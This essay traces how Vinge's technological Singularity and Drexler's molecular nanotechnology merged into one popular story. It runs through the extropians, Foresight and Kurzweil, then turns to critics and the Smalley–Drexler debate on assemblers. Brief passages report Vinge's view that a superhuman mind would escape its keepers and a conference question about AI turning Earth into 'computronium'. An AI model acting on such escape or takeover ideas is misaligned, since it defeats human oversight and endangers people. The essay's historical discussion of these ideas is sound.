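Vinge's *Omni* piece came three years before Drexler's book. The blogger Socrates (2012) reproduces the page in *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity* and calls it the first use of the term in its present technological sense. Vinge wrote in *Omni* that people were about to speed up the evolution of intelligence, and that it hardly mattered whether they did so in silicon or in DNA. He thought science-fiction writers already felt the effect, since an author who wanted a comprehensible world more than a century ahead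 needed to put a nuclear war in between.

Drexler's paper on molecular engineering had come out in 1981, so Vinge could have read it. But the paper is about protein design, molecular machinery and very dense computers, and it makes no argument about minds greater than human ones. Vinge also didn't need a new manufacturing technology to make his case, because he thought the means of creating such minds unimportant.

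*Marooned in Realtime* (1986) also begins its account of the Singularity with intelligence. Its characters come out of suspended animation after fifty million years and find the Earth empty. The introduction to *Singularities*, a 2013 study of science fiction and technoculture, lists the explanations they consider and reject, including alien invasion, ecological collapse and nuclear war. One character argues instead that by 2200 people could increase human intelligence, and that within another fifty years or so they could probably achieve any goal they could state objectively and without contradiction. Fifty years after that, their goals would have made no sense to earlier people. She calls this "a Singularity, a place where extrapolation breaks down". According to the summary in the Long Now Foundation's *The Singularity*, innovations that had once taken years were taking months and then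 days when the record stopped.

The Long Now Foundation dates the novel and two linked stories to 1984–86, so Vinge must have written most of the novel before Drexler's book came out.

### Four routes, none of them nanotechnology

The 1993 essay opens with four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers, networks together with their users, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge (1993) points out that the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, and in his 2003 comments he says that the fourth does too, indirectly. He based his 1993 forecast on the steady improvement of ordinary computers over the previous few decades, though he could have cited assemblers as a source of hardware.

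Drexler's machines would have helped Vinge's case in two places, but Vinge did not use them. The first concerns computing power. At a 1992 workshop held by the computer maker Thinking Machines Corporation, most participants thought that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that a single neuron does far more than generally believed, in which case computers might be ten billion times too weak. Vinge conceded that if this minority was right, hardware might stop improving long before it matched the brain, and there might never be a Singularity. Yet Drexler had calculated that a molecular processor would take up about a trillionth of the volume of a 1980s one, which in theory is more than enough to make up the difference.

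The second place is Vinge's discussion of links to the brain. He estimated that a connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second, but it would need an enormous web of electrodes placed with great precision. Adding a channel to the brain's existing ones would be harder still. He suggested letting the electrodes and the brain develop together in an animal embryo. The essay never mentions Drexler's cell repair machines, which would be an obvious tool for the job.

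Nanotechnology was still missing from Vinge's list five years later. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the Singularity. Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that thirteen did so, Vinge replied to each, and an open email discussion followed for two weeks in September. Near the end of it, Vinge ranked the possible futures by likelihood. He thought the most likely was a very sudden Singularity arising from networks of many small processors, followed by no Singularity at all, because programmers never learn to manage complexity. Improved human intelligence tied for third with a gentle merging of humanity and its machines into one superorganism.

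### What Drexler supplied

*Engines of Creation* is one of 32 entries in the source list of Vinge's 1993 essay. Vinge refers to it in only two passages. In the first, he praises Drexler's insights into "how far technical improvement may go".

Vinge expected developments that people had placed a million years away to arrive within a century, but he described almost none of them. Drexler had worked out in some detail what might be possible, such as machines that repair cells and factories that double in hours. His work gave readers a reason to think that a superhuman mind could change the physical world soon after it appeared.

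The philosopher Max More, a leading advocate of using technology to improve human beings, wrote in his 1998 comment that he expected a superintelligence's effects to be gradual, because it would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and companies. Physical changes would take time, he wrote, unless "full-blown nanotechnology and robotics" already existed. Without something like assemblers, Vinge's superhuman minds would have to work with ordinary factories.

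Drexler, who had always argued from physical law, also expected technology to plateau when it reached natural limits. The character in *Marooned in Realtime* recognises no limit except logical contradiction. In 1998 the physicist Michael Nielsen objected that nature rules out some goals that are easy to state. For example, sending a signal faster than light would probably be impossible for any machine, however intelligent. Vinge accepted that some clear goals are unattainable.

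Drexler thought people could confine superhuman machines and then safely examine and use their results. Vinge disagreed because he thought a mind much faster than its keepers would eventually find a way out.

In the second passage, Vinge borrows a fear from Drexler. When he asks how bad life after the Singularity could be, he begins with human extinction. He then adds in parentheses that, as Drexler said of nanotechnology, governments might "simply decide that they no longer need citizens". The essay uses the word "nanotechnology" only here.

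In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler argued that even the cruellest states have needed people as workers, and that advanced technology would end that need. Vinge listed the resulting danger among those of the Singularity, but it could arise without a Singularity or any machine more intelligent than a human. It requires machines that can do the work and a government that doesn't care what happens to the people.

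### Riches without superhuman minds

In the 1993 essay, Vinge calls superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity". He expected that without it there would be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He was commenting on von Neumann's remark about accelerating progress, not on assemblers, but few technologies could produce a larger glut.

Vinge took this picture from Gunther Stent, a molecular biologist who predicted in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969) that progress would end. Vinge notes that Stent himself said the creation of greater-than-human intelligence would upset this prediction.

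In the essay, Vinge imagines very powerful computers that nobody can improve further, because nobody has managed to automate the design work. In 1998 he applied the same reasoning to nanotechnology. In his comment for Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had written that assemblers without superintelligence would bring very fast progress by the standards of the day, but no Singularity. He thought complex machines and medical instruments would still be extremely hard to design, and guessed that it would take several years before nanotechnology made most things. Vinge agreed that there would be no Singularity, but thought tools and design problems would become so complex that "progress as a whole would level off".

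Drexler's design-ahead would postpone this problem without solving it. Once engineers had used up the designs they had prepared in advance, they could produce new products only as fast as they designed them. An aircraft, for example, might take eight years to design and two to build. If nanofactories cut the two years to almost nothing, the next aircraft would be ready 20 per cent sooner, but every later one would still take eight years. Cheap prototypes would also shorten the design work, but they wouldn't eliminate it.

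Absorbing new technology takes time too. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), More gives the example of companies that had used computers for decades but saw a clear effect on productivity only in the mid-1990s, once they had reorganised their work around the machines. Anders Sandberg, another of the thirteen commentators, similarly wrote in 1998 that people who can make powerful nanodevices may not know how to use them efficiently, and that making something useful might be very hard.

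These are good reasons to expect delays, but they don't show that progress would level off. Hanson saw no basis for that prediction. He argued that although one person can handle only so much complexity, groups already understand things that no member understands alone. Damien Sullivan, another commentator, had heard that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747. He suggested that companies and markets are already a kind of superhuman intelligence, so in one sense the Singularity has happened. Vinge recalled hearing this idea at a 1982 conference on artificial intelligence, where someone in the audience said that people and machines had merged into a superorganism centuries earlier.

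Hanson's objection is strong, because technology has become much more complex over the past two centuries without stopping. But Vinge's definition does not depend on progress levelling off. If thousands of engineers kept improving assemblers for centuries, that would not be a Singularity by his definition, no matter how rich everyone became, because the engineers would still be human and other people could follow what they were trying to do.

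Vinge explored such worlds in his fiction. He describes the "Slow Zone" of his novels as a region where "lots of neat things happen" but technology stops advancing after a few hundred years, and people remember the late twentieth century as the "era of failed dreams". According to the Long Now Foundation's *What If the Singularity Does Not Happen*, the futures he sketched in a 2007 talk included people who stay youthful for centuries and therefore care about the distant future. Drexler had promised similarly long, youthful lives from cell repair machines. Vinge thought that ageing could end even without a Singularity.

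Drexler did not expect assemblers to arrive without better designers. The breakthrough he envisioned included automated engineering systems, which would remove the obstacle that Vinge described. It is less clear whether Vinge would have considered a machine superhuman if it could design engines but not hold a conversation.

Vinge's nearest comment concerns uploads. Bostrom had suggested nanotechnology would provide enough computing power to copy outstanding human brains and run them at high speed. Vinge replied in the email discussion that he had not dismissed it. He thought the copies would be only weakly superhuman, because their own minds would not become much greater, but the outside world would still see "a form of superhumanity". Molecular nanotechnology could therefore lead to a Singularity in Vinge's sense if it produced such minds. Bostrom thought superintelligence might be enough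 without nanotechnology. Nobody would then turn the Earth into a giant computer within a few days, but the world could still change radically in a short time.

### Surges, horizons and explosions

In his reply to Sandberg, Vinge agrees that people can reasonably apply "singularity" to technical progress in several ways, and says that he uses it in only one of them. Elsewhere in the replies, he says the term's greatest weakness is that it suggests something becomes infinite, which he never meant.

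Vinge's definition of the Singularity doesn't depend on speed either. In his 2003 comments, he counts both a "hard takeoff", in which superhuman minds take control within a few hundred hours, and a "soft takeoff", which lasts decades or perhaps more than a century, as Singularities. If assemblers transformed the world's factories in a month without producing superhuman minds, the change would be far faster than a soft takeoff but would not be a Singularity by his definition.

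Other writers did define the Singularity by the speed and extent of change. More's use of the word shows how flexible it was. In 1998 he criticised Vinge's idea and concluded, "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity". He thought progress would accelerate but economic forces and institutions would prevent a sudden break. Four years later he expected much the same thing but called it a Singularity. In the conversation with Kurzweil, More lists three meanings of the term. The first is a horizon beyond which people can't say anything useful about the future. The second is a runaway of superintelligent machines that leaves humans behind. The third is "Singularity as Surge", a historically brief but continuous change from the human condition to one without ageing and with much greater intelligence.

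Superintelligence was still central to More's account, as a driver of the surge. But he expected people to pass through the change in stages, and thought it fairly likely that very long life would come before superintelligence. If assemblers ended ageing, More's Singularity could be well under way before anyone built a superhuman mind, whereas Vinge's would not have started.

Sandberg collected nine meanings from the literature in *An Overview of Models of Technological Singularity* (2010). Applying each of them to a world with assemblers but no superhuman minds gives very different answers:

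| Meaning | What has to happen | Would assemblers be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology, the economy and society change ever faster | Yes, while the acceleration lasted |
| Self-improving technology | Better tools speed up the development of still better ones | Yes |
| Intelligence explosion | Minds repeatedly create more intelligent minds | No |
| Emergence of superintelligence | A mind far greater than human appears | No |
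| Prediction horizon | People can no longer foresee what comes next | Possibly |
| Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation | Possibly |
| Complexity disaster | Growing complexity makes society unstable and causes a crisis | Only if they caused such a crisis |
| Inflexion point | Growth stops speeding up and begins to slow down | Yes, if a boom then levelled off |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress becomes infinite within a finite time | No |

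If assemblers brought a great boom and progress then levelled off, the turning point would be a Singularity in the "inflexion point" sense. Vinge, however, described the same course of events as a future without a Singularity.

The "prediction horizon" is also hard to apply to assemblers. They could upset every forecast about jobs, prices and war, yet Drexler wrote a book about what would follow their arrival. He could do this because he reasoned from physical law about machines that people would design for human purposes. Vinge thought such forecasting would fail once superhuman minds chose the purposes.

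Even among enthusiasts, nanotechnology came to look like the less shocking of the two ideas. In 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence who had also taken part in the 1998 discussion, published a scale of "future shock levels". It sorts people by the most extreme technology they can contemplate calmly:

| Level | Typical ideas | Who is comfortable with them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Technology already in everyday use | Most people |
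| 1 | Virtual reality, living to a hundred | Readers of technology magazines |
| 2 | Medical immortality, travel between planets, major genetic engineering | Science-fiction fans |
| 3 | Nanotechnology, human-level AI, uploading | Transhumanists |
| 4 | The Singularity, minds far beyond human ones | A small group who called themselves Singularitarians |

The Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels* introduced the scale with the question "How much change can you handle?" It suggested that people have probably found their own level when the lower ones seem boring and the higher ones look flaky. Drexler's own institute was publicising a scale that put nanotechnology one level below the top, though it said it was not endorsing any level as correct.

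The scale ranks ideas by how startling they are, not by whether one technology causes another, so someone could accept level 3 and still doubt that level 4 would ever follow. But the order matches Vinge's distinction, because it puts assemblers and human-level AI on the same level and reserves a higher one for minds that surpass human ones.

"Three Major Singularity Schools", a 2007 essay by Yudkowsky, sorts arguments about the Singularity into three schools. The first, accelerating change, holds that each advance in technology speeds up the next. Its bolder members, notably Kurzweil, expect progress to follow smooth curves that let them predict when inventions will arrive. The second, the event horizon, is Vinge's view that minds smarter than human ones will make the future stranger than any number of new gadgets could. In its strong form, it holds that nobody can predict that future at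 all. The third, the intelligence explosion, is Good's, and Yudkowsky belonged to it.

Yudkowsky thought that the three schools' basic claims support one another but that their strong claims conflict. For example, extending today's curves to the end of the century, past the arrival of superhuman AI, contradicts the event horizon school's claim that the future beyond that point is unpredictable. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion school by assuming that progress will continue at its old pace even with much cleverer designers.

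Drexler's assemblers fit most easily into the first school, as an especially powerful example of tools that make better tools. In the other two schools, they matter only if they help create greater minds, or once such minds can use them. Some later writers on AI narrowed their terms to avoid confusing the three. *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2* lists accelerating change and the limits of prediction as meanings of "technological singularity", then covers only the intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky complained in his 2007 essay that most people mashed the three schools together into "Singularity paste".

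## How nanotechnology and the Singularity became one popular story

By the time Yudkowsky complained about "Singularity paste" in 2007, people interested in nanotechnology and people interested in the Singularity had been reading the same books and going to the same meetings for almost two decades. Vinge had kept the two ideas apart, but most of the people who spread them did not. The version that finally reached a mass audience was Ray Kurzweil's, in which molecular machines join people to their computers.

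### Stiegler and the extropians

An early example is "The Gentle Seduction", a story by the American writer Marc Stiegler that the magazine *Analog* published in April 1989. Its heroine, an ordinary woman, worries about each new technology until she tries it. She encounters headband computers, then molecular machines, renewed youth and immortality. In an online note on *The Gentle Seduction*, Leveau-Vallier (2016) quotes the line that marks the end of her doubts: "And then, it just didn't seem to matter". As WordDisk's *Marc Stiegler* explains, most people in the story are more willing to swallow a pill that mends a bad back than one that puts a computer in the forehead.

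Vinge had found it nearly impossible to write about the far side of a Singularity. Stiegler could follow one woman through it because she changes in small steps and remains recognisably herself. Nanotechnology keeps the steps small, since a machine that repairs a spine from inside is similar to one that adds to a brain, and someone who has accepted the repair has less reason to refuse the addition. The publisher of Stiegler's 1990 collection *The Gentle Seduction* told readers that "the transformation of humanity through nanotechnology has begun".

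The extropians, a loose group of enthusiasts for long life, intelligent machines and free markets, adopted both nanotechnology and the Singularity. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) traces the group to *Extropy* magazine, which Max More and Tom Morrow started in 1988. They founded the Extropy Institute in 1992, and in the mid-1990s many people first encountered transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to outgrow human limits, through its mailing list.

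More also compiled a lexicon for the movement. Its third version (More, 2001) defines the Singularity as a time when human development accelerates enormously, "powered by nanotech, neuroscience, AI, and perhaps uploading", so that nobody can reliably conceive of anything beyond it. More credits the entry to Vinge, 1986. The claim about the limits of foresight is Vinge's, but the list of causes, which begins with nanotechnology, is not. Readers who learned the word from the lexicon would have assumed that assemblers had been part of the idea from the start.

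*Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, by Hibbert, Eder and colleagues, lists *Engines of Creation* and Stiegler's book among ten basic works, along with Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*. One of its definitions of the Singularity is the moment when progress is fastest, before technology nears its physical limits and slows down. This is close to Drexler's idea of a leap followed by a plateau. According to the FAQ, some people expect nanotechnology to cause the Singularity, and Drexler reportedly expected this well before 2035, the most common guess.

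Yet their own estimate of the date is based entirely on ordinary computers and does not involve assemblers. They put the brain's raw capacity at 10<sup>17</sup> bits a second. In 1998, a hundred personal computers, which together cost about as much as hiring one engineer, could process about 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits a second, 50,000 times too few. If performance per dollar doubled every two years, sixteen doublings would close the gap by about 2030.

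### Minsky's replacement brain

Marvin Minsky, Drexler's doctoral supervisor and an adviser to the Foresight Institute, did more than anyone to connect the two circles. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, published in *Scientific American* in October 1994, he argued that robots will inherit the earth because people will turn themselves into robots (Minsky, 1994).

Minsky begins with ageing. Medicine has raised the average lifespan but hardly changed the maximum, which remains near 115 years. People can replace worn-out hearts and joints, but a replacement brain must copy the original's connections. Minsky thought it need not copy every detail, because each system in an organism has evolved to be insensitive to most of what happens inside its parts, so a copy has to reproduce only the effects that each part has on the others.

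Nanotechnology would then build the new brain. A million construction machines, each placing a thousand parts a second, could assemble a trillion components in about 17 minutes. Minsky also expected the new brain's memory to be small. The psychologist Thomas Landauer had found that people retain no more than about two bits a second from text, pictures or music. At twelve hours a day for a century, that comes to about three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds.

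The manufacturing estimate is sound if the machines exist. The memory estimate is weaker, because Landauer measured what people remembered in tests, and Minsky only supposed that skills such as skiing have similar limits. Minsky also admitted that, as with Drexler's copied brain, the builders would first have to learn how each synapse behaves.

### "Confronting Singularity"

Foresight took up the Singularity around the turn of the century. An invitation that Ken Kittlitz (2000) forwarded to an online discussion list names Drexler, Kurzweil and Vinge among the guests at the institute's 1999 gathering. Foresight called the next one, held in Palo Alto in May 2000, "Engines of Creation 2000: Confronting Singularity". The organisers expected "strong" nanotechnology, advanced machine intelligence and the end of ageing within one to three decades.

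The Foresight Institute used Vinge's term "Singularity" but did not accept that it put the future beyond prediction. *Engines of Creation 2000* (2000), the institute's announcement, mentions the view that even the best projections are useless beyond a Singularity and replies, "Foresight disagrees". The institute had a practical reason to disagree, since it existed to influence how nanotechnology arrived. According to the version that John Grigg (2000) copied to the extropians' mailing list, participants would discuss who should get the technology first and whether they could prevent wars fought with it. Such plans make sense only if people can foresee some of their effects.

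Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) lists sessions on both nanotechnology and the Singularity. Peter Voss asked participants to assume that human-level AI was 5 to 30 years away and could redesign itself, and then to consider whether anyone could predict its goals. Robin Hanson led a session on how much nanotechnology would speed up economic growth. Josh Hall observed that with mature nanotechnology people could build spaceships in their garages, and asked whether they would be able to design them. Hall was raising Vinge's earlier worry about complexity with an audience of nanotechnologists.

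Not everyone there was convinced. Brian Atkins (2000), who was backing Yudkowsky's new institute for AI, told the extropians he was surprised "at how conservative many of the people there were".

John Smart, whom the programme listed to introduce the Singularity, published his history of the idea nine months later. He grouped together three books of the 1980s, Minsky's *The Society of Mind*, *Engines of Creation* and Moravec's *Mind Children*, and credited them with bringing accelerating change to the general public. He also praised their authors for risking their reputations. The grouping shows how enthusiasts in 2001 saw their past, but it is poor evidence of where the Singularity came from, since all three books appeared after Vinge's *Omni* piece. Smart guessed that only a few tens of thousands of people had come across the idea, and he expected Foresight to help make it mainstream.

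### Kurzweil's three revolutions

Kurzweil, an inventor known for a machine that reads aloud to blind people, reached far more readers than Foresight did. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) defines the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so fast and its effects so deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. This definition can include any powerful technology, whereas Vinge's requires a superhuman mind.

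Kurzweil's main argument is that the rate of progress doubles every decade. He applied it to nanotechnology in a debate with a Nobel Prize winner who had said that nobody would see self-replicating molecular machines for a hundred years. Kurzweil agreed that they were a hundred years away at the current pace, but said the wait would be only 25 years. Ten years of progress at twice the current rate, ten at four times and five at eight times add up to 20 + 40 + 40, or a hundred years of progress at the current rate. With smooth doubling, that much progress takes about thirty years. The arithmetic therefore holds up fairly well, but the estimate depends on molecular manufacturing speeding up at the same rate as technology in general.

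Kurzweil expected three overlapping revolutions, and he set out their timing in *Reinventing humanity* (2006), an article for *The Futurist*:

| Revolution | What it contributes | When he expected it |
|---|---|---|
| Genetics | Control over genes, to prevent disease and slow ageing | Full effects by 2020 |
| Nanotechnology | Bodies, brains and products rebuilt molecule by molecule | Main breakthroughs around 2025 |
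| Robotics, by which he chiefly meant AI | Thinking that exceeds human ability | Human level in 2029 |

Genetics comes first because its tools already existed. Researchers could, for example, switch off a gene by destroying the RNA that carries its message. But living things must build with proteins, which are weak and slow, so Kurzweil thought genetic engineering could never match machines designed from scratch. He quotes Moravec's remark that improved humans would still be "second-class robots". Drexler had proposed the same move from protein to stronger materials in 1981.

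Nanotechnology would supply faster three-dimensional circuits. It would also supply nanobots, robots a few thousandths of a millimetre across, which could scan a living brain in enough detail for engineers to copy its methods. Nanobots would also link human and machine thought. Billions of them would travel through the brain's capillaries and communicate wirelessly with nearby neurons and with one another. They could cut an existing connection by suppressing a neuron's signals, or create a new one by passing signals between distant neurons. They could also replace the signals from the senses with those of a virtual world, or connect the brain directly to an AI program.

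In this scheme, the machine part soon outgrows the brain. The brain has about a hundred trillion connections and little room for more, while Kurzweil expected the machine part to double in power at least once a year. Nanobots that began with a thousandth of the brain's capacity would match it after ten years and have a thousand times its capacity after twenty. Much like Stiegler's heroine, people would gradually become mostly machine, with no single moment at which machines replaced them. For this reason, Kurzweil insisted that the resulting intelligence would still be human.

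Kurzweil arrived at the year 2045 by a different calculation. He estimated that a human brain performs 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second and that all human brains together perform 10<sup>26</sup>. He then extended the trend in the price of computing and chose the year in which the machine intelligence created would be a billion times as powerful as all the human intelligence of his day. He based the date on computing, as the extropians did in their estimate, but people would need nanobots to take part in the change.

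Kurzweil's curves support his case for nanobots much less than his case for computers. He pointed out that the working parts of machines were shrinking more than fourfold per decade in each dimension, and that those in electronics were already smaller than 100 nanometres. But he conceded that none of these devices could assemble others like itself, a step he called essential. Chipmakers shrink parts by improving how they print patterns on silicon, and no amount of progress in printing produces a machine that places molecules, or one that can sit beside a neuron and control its firing.

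In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps his predictions of human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. He still expects nanobots to enter the brain through the capillaries in the 2030s, but now describes them as connecting the upper layers of the neocortex, the brain's outer sheet, to simulated neurons in remote data centres. He now defines the Singularity as this expansion of the mind, which brings his definition closer to Vinge's. In 2005 he predicted that devices in the 2020s would make almost any product from cheap materials and information. He now expects mature nanotechnology in the 2030s, after human-level AI instead of four years before it.

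Kurzweil clearly drew on Drexler's work, but his 2005 book leaves Drexler out of its history of the word "Singularity", which runs from von Neumann through Good, Vinge and Moravec to Smart. Kurzweil does thank Drexler for contributing to the book's dialogues, and names Freitas and Merkle as his expert readers on nanotechnology. In *The 21st Century*, a talk from November 2000, Kurzweil (2001) said that many of his scenarios depended on combining nanotechnology with biological systems.

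### Grey goo and Bill Joy

The fears about the two technologies merged as well. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler had warned that tough artificial "bacteria" able to eat almost anything might outcompete real ones and reduce the living world to dust within days. He reported that people in the field called this the "gray goo problem". Replicators that nobody could stop would pose this danger even if they had no intelligence.

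Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, discussed this danger alongside that of superhuman machines in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired* (Joy, 2000). He dates his anxiety to autumn 1998, when he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar after both had spoken at a conference. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book about intelligent machines, and until then Joy had considered such machines science fiction. Joy later reread *Engines of Creation* and was dismayed at how little he remembered of its chapters on danger.

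Joy argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics share a risk that nuclear weapons do not. Their products can copy themselves, and a small group might make them with knowledge and ordinary equipment, whereas a bomb needs rare materials and large facilities. He proposed "relinquishment", giving up research on the most dangerous technologies. In 2005 Kurzweil built his hopeful scheme on the same three fields that Joy had grouped together as a warning.

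Foresight already had a partial answer to Joy's essay. In February 1999, twelve people, including Drexler, Merkle and Christine Peterson, had taken part in a workshop to draft safety guidelines for molecular nanotechnology. They were still debating whether to publish the guidelines widely when the essay appeared. Joy took part in the Palo Alto gathering a month later, as Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Foresight/IMM Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) shows.

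Kurzweil accepted a narrow form of relinquishment. He supported Foresight's proposal that nobody should build machines able to replicate in the natural environment without human control, but thought wider bans would sacrifice cures and prosperity. In 2000, Robert Freitas addressed the fear of such machines by calculating how fast they could consume the biosphere. Replicators give off heat as they work, and if they worked slowly enough to warm the planet by only about four degrees, they would need about twenty months. Faster ones would give off more heat and be easier to detect. People would therefore have time to notice an attack, but might not have the means to stop it.

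The phrase "grey goo" stayed in use after Drexler abandoned the design it described. By 2004 he had dropped free-standing replicators from his plans, and he told the journal *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term. He worried more about deliberate abuse of the technology, but swarms of mindless machines made a better story.

The image of a consumed planet later moved from nanotechnology to AI. *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey, 2007) reports on a Singularity conference in San Francisco that drew about 600 people. One question there was whether an AI might turn the whole Earth, people included, into "computronium", matter arranged for computing. The machines in this scenario would be serving a purpose, so the defences Freitas had in mind would have to outwit them as well as detect them. Kurzweil thought people could at least try to manage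 nanotechnology, but he believed superintelligence "by its nature cannot be controlled".

### Is technology accelerating?

The German philosopher Alfred Nordmann challenged the merged story's basic premise, that technology is accelerating. In "Singular Simplicity", a 2008 article for *IEEE Spectrum*, he doubted that it is accelerating at all when measured by its effect on people's lives. People who saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars and aircraft arguably went through greater changes than their grandchildren did.

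Kurzweil's broadest evidence is a plot of key events from fifteen lists, most of which begin with the distant origins of the universe or of life. The gaps between events shrink steadily towards the present. The personal computer and the World Wide Web, for example, are fourteen years apart. But people who compile such lists know the recent past in much more detail, and nobody picks out Stone Age events fourteen years apart, so all fifteen compilers can share the same bias. The extropians had noticed this problem with a similar curve, and Hibbert and colleagues warn that it could be "observational selection bias".

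The record for computing is much stronger, because engineers can measure how many calculations a dollar buys. Progress in AI since 2008 has also been too fast to fit a general slowdown. Nordmann's objection still applies to extending one curve to everything else, since rapid progress in chips and software has not brought equally rapid progress in the machines Drexler described.

Nordmann had made a different complaint in "If and Then" (2007), a paper on the ethics of nanotechnology. He argued that writers begin with a conditional, such as "if nanobots can extend the brain", and go on to a consequence that supposedly demands attention now. They thereby turn a mere possibility into something people must prepare for, and it competes with present problems for their concern. One reply comes from Bostrom, who writes that even unlikely technologies deserve serious attention if their effects would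 be extreme. That is a good reason to study assemblers, but not to predict when they will arrive. The merged story is especially open to Nordmann's criticism because it depends on several conditionals. If molecular manufacturing, safe brain nanobots and a working theory of the brain each had an independent 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2045, the chance of all three arriving by then would be one in eight.

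### Religion and ideology

Other critics read the Singularity as a religious story in technical language. The novelist Ken MacLeod popularised the joke that it is "the Rapture for nerds". Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the case at length in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), which compares Moravec's and Kurzweil's predictions with Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In both, people trapped in a corrupt world and failing bodies expect a new world and new bodies soon.

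Much in the 2005 book supports this reading. Kurzweil divides history into six epochs. In the last, "The Universe Wakes Up", intelligence spreads from the Earth and fills all matter, which he describes as the destiny of the universe. Bostrom traces a similar version of the Singularity to the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, and says that it never caught on among transhumanists. He does acknowledge the charge of "cultishness". When he and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, one of their aims was to free the movement from it.

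Kurzweil replied that he had reached his conclusions by studying trends, not by faith. He is right that a resemblance to religion doesn't make a prediction false, since the strength of diamond and the price of computing don't depend on people's hopes. But Geraci's comparison helps explain why the merger of the two ideas was so popular. Assemblers would provide a new body, AI a greater mind, and uploading an escape from death. Together they make a complete story of salvation, which may persuade readers to accept the weaker predictions along with the stronger ones.

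In "One Half a Manifesto" (2000), the computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier called the outlook an ideology, which he named "cybernetic totalism". It holds that people, life and matter are all fundamentally information processing. Someone who believes this will expect biology and physics to become as easy to change as software, and therefore expect progress in computers to bring progress in everything else. Lanier objected that even software had not kept pace with computer hardware, because large programs had stayed fragile and hard to write while hardware improved enormously.

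Kurzweil answered that software had improved too, in its algorithms as well as its price. Later progress in AI has supported him, because programs that learn from data have acquired many abilities that nobody knew how to program by hand. But Lanier's criticism also applies to manipulating matter, because a better program cannot make a chemical reaction possible.

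## Can molecular assemblers be built?

Drexler's breakthrough and Kurzweil's nanobots both depend on molecular assemblers, which nobody has built. The best-known argument that they can never be built came from Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, which are hollow cages of carbon atoms. In his September 2001 Scientific American article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, he asked how soon Drexler's tiny robots would arrive and said the simple answer was never.

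### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley argued that an assembler's arms would not fit in the space where they had to work, which he called the "fat fingers" problem. The electrons that two bonded atoms share also respond to every other atom nearby. When an arm brings a new atom to a surface, it therefore disturbs the bonds around the target, and the neighbouring atoms may shift or bond to the wrong atom. Smalley concluded that an assembler would have to control every atom in the region at once, with a separate arm for each. The region is only about a nanometre across, which is too small for that many arms, since the arms are themselves made of atoms.

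The "sticky fingers" problem arises when the arm tries to release an atom. A tool has to bond to a reactive atom to carry it. When the arm pulls back, the atom stays behind only if its new bond holds and its bond to the tool breaks. Otherwise the atom leaves with the tool, perhaps with a piece of the workpiece. Smalley thought an assembler would often be unable to release its atom in the right spot, and he considered both this and the "fat fingers" problem fundamental.

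Drexler and several colleagues answered later that year that many reactions involve only two molecules. A machine can fix one to a surface and hold the other with a single tool. The atoms within each molecule stay bonded to their neighbours, so the machine doesn't need a separate finger for each atom. In a 2003 open letter, Drexler added that he had always proposed to position reactive molecules, not individual atoms. Enzymes and ribosomes build precise molecules without such fingers, so the problems of fat and sticky fingers don't rule out all molecular construction.

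### Enzymes, water and the end of the exchange

In December 2003, *Chemical & Engineering News* printed an exchange of four letters, beginning with Drexler's, as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, with an introduction by Baum (2003). Smalley agreed that a device like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry. But he wrote that enzymes work in water and so can't build anything that water attacks. Living things make wood and bone, but not steel, titanium or crystalline silicon. A machine that worked without water, he argued, would need chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". He also asked where the machine would get its enzymes and how it would detect a damaged one.

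Smalley overstated enzymes' need for water. In 1984 the chemists Aleksey Zaks and Alexander Klibanov had shown that a digestive enzyme from pigs works at 100 °C in an organic liquid containing almost no water. But Smalley was right that enzymes don't build metals or semiconductors.

Drexler replied that his nanofactories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and arms would bring the molecules together, and positioning them would achieve much of what a catalyst does. A machine can hold two molecules in the best orientation while their vibrations make them collide more than a trillion times a second, and it can keep other molecules away. Chemists already make metals, semiconductors, diamond and nanotubes in solution or from vapour, and the machine would use similar reactions but position the molecules more precisely. If a reaction gave the wrong product, engineers would change the conditions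 or choose a different target.

In his last letter, Smalley agreed that a robot arm could make two molecules react, but said that it would usually be the wrong reaction. He had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably. He insisted that the arm would need something like an enzyme at its tip, and therefore a liquid. He ended by accusing Drexler and the people around him of frightening children with stories of self-replicating robots. The exchange stopped there, and Smalley died in 2005.

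By then Drexler had refuted Smalley's objection about fingers. He had also shown that water is not essential for making hard materials, since factories grow silicon and diamond without it. But he had not shown that many reactions would be reliable. The magazine illustrated one of his proposals, in which a tool pushes a reactive carbon atom into a strained double bond. The tool then twists 90 degrees to break half of its own double bond to the carbon, and pulls away to break the rest. This is a sensible way to keep the atom from sticking to the tool, but nobody had tried it. On damaged parts and errors, Drexler referred Smalley to *Nanosystems*, which proposes spare components and machines that tolerate failures, but these also existed only as designs.

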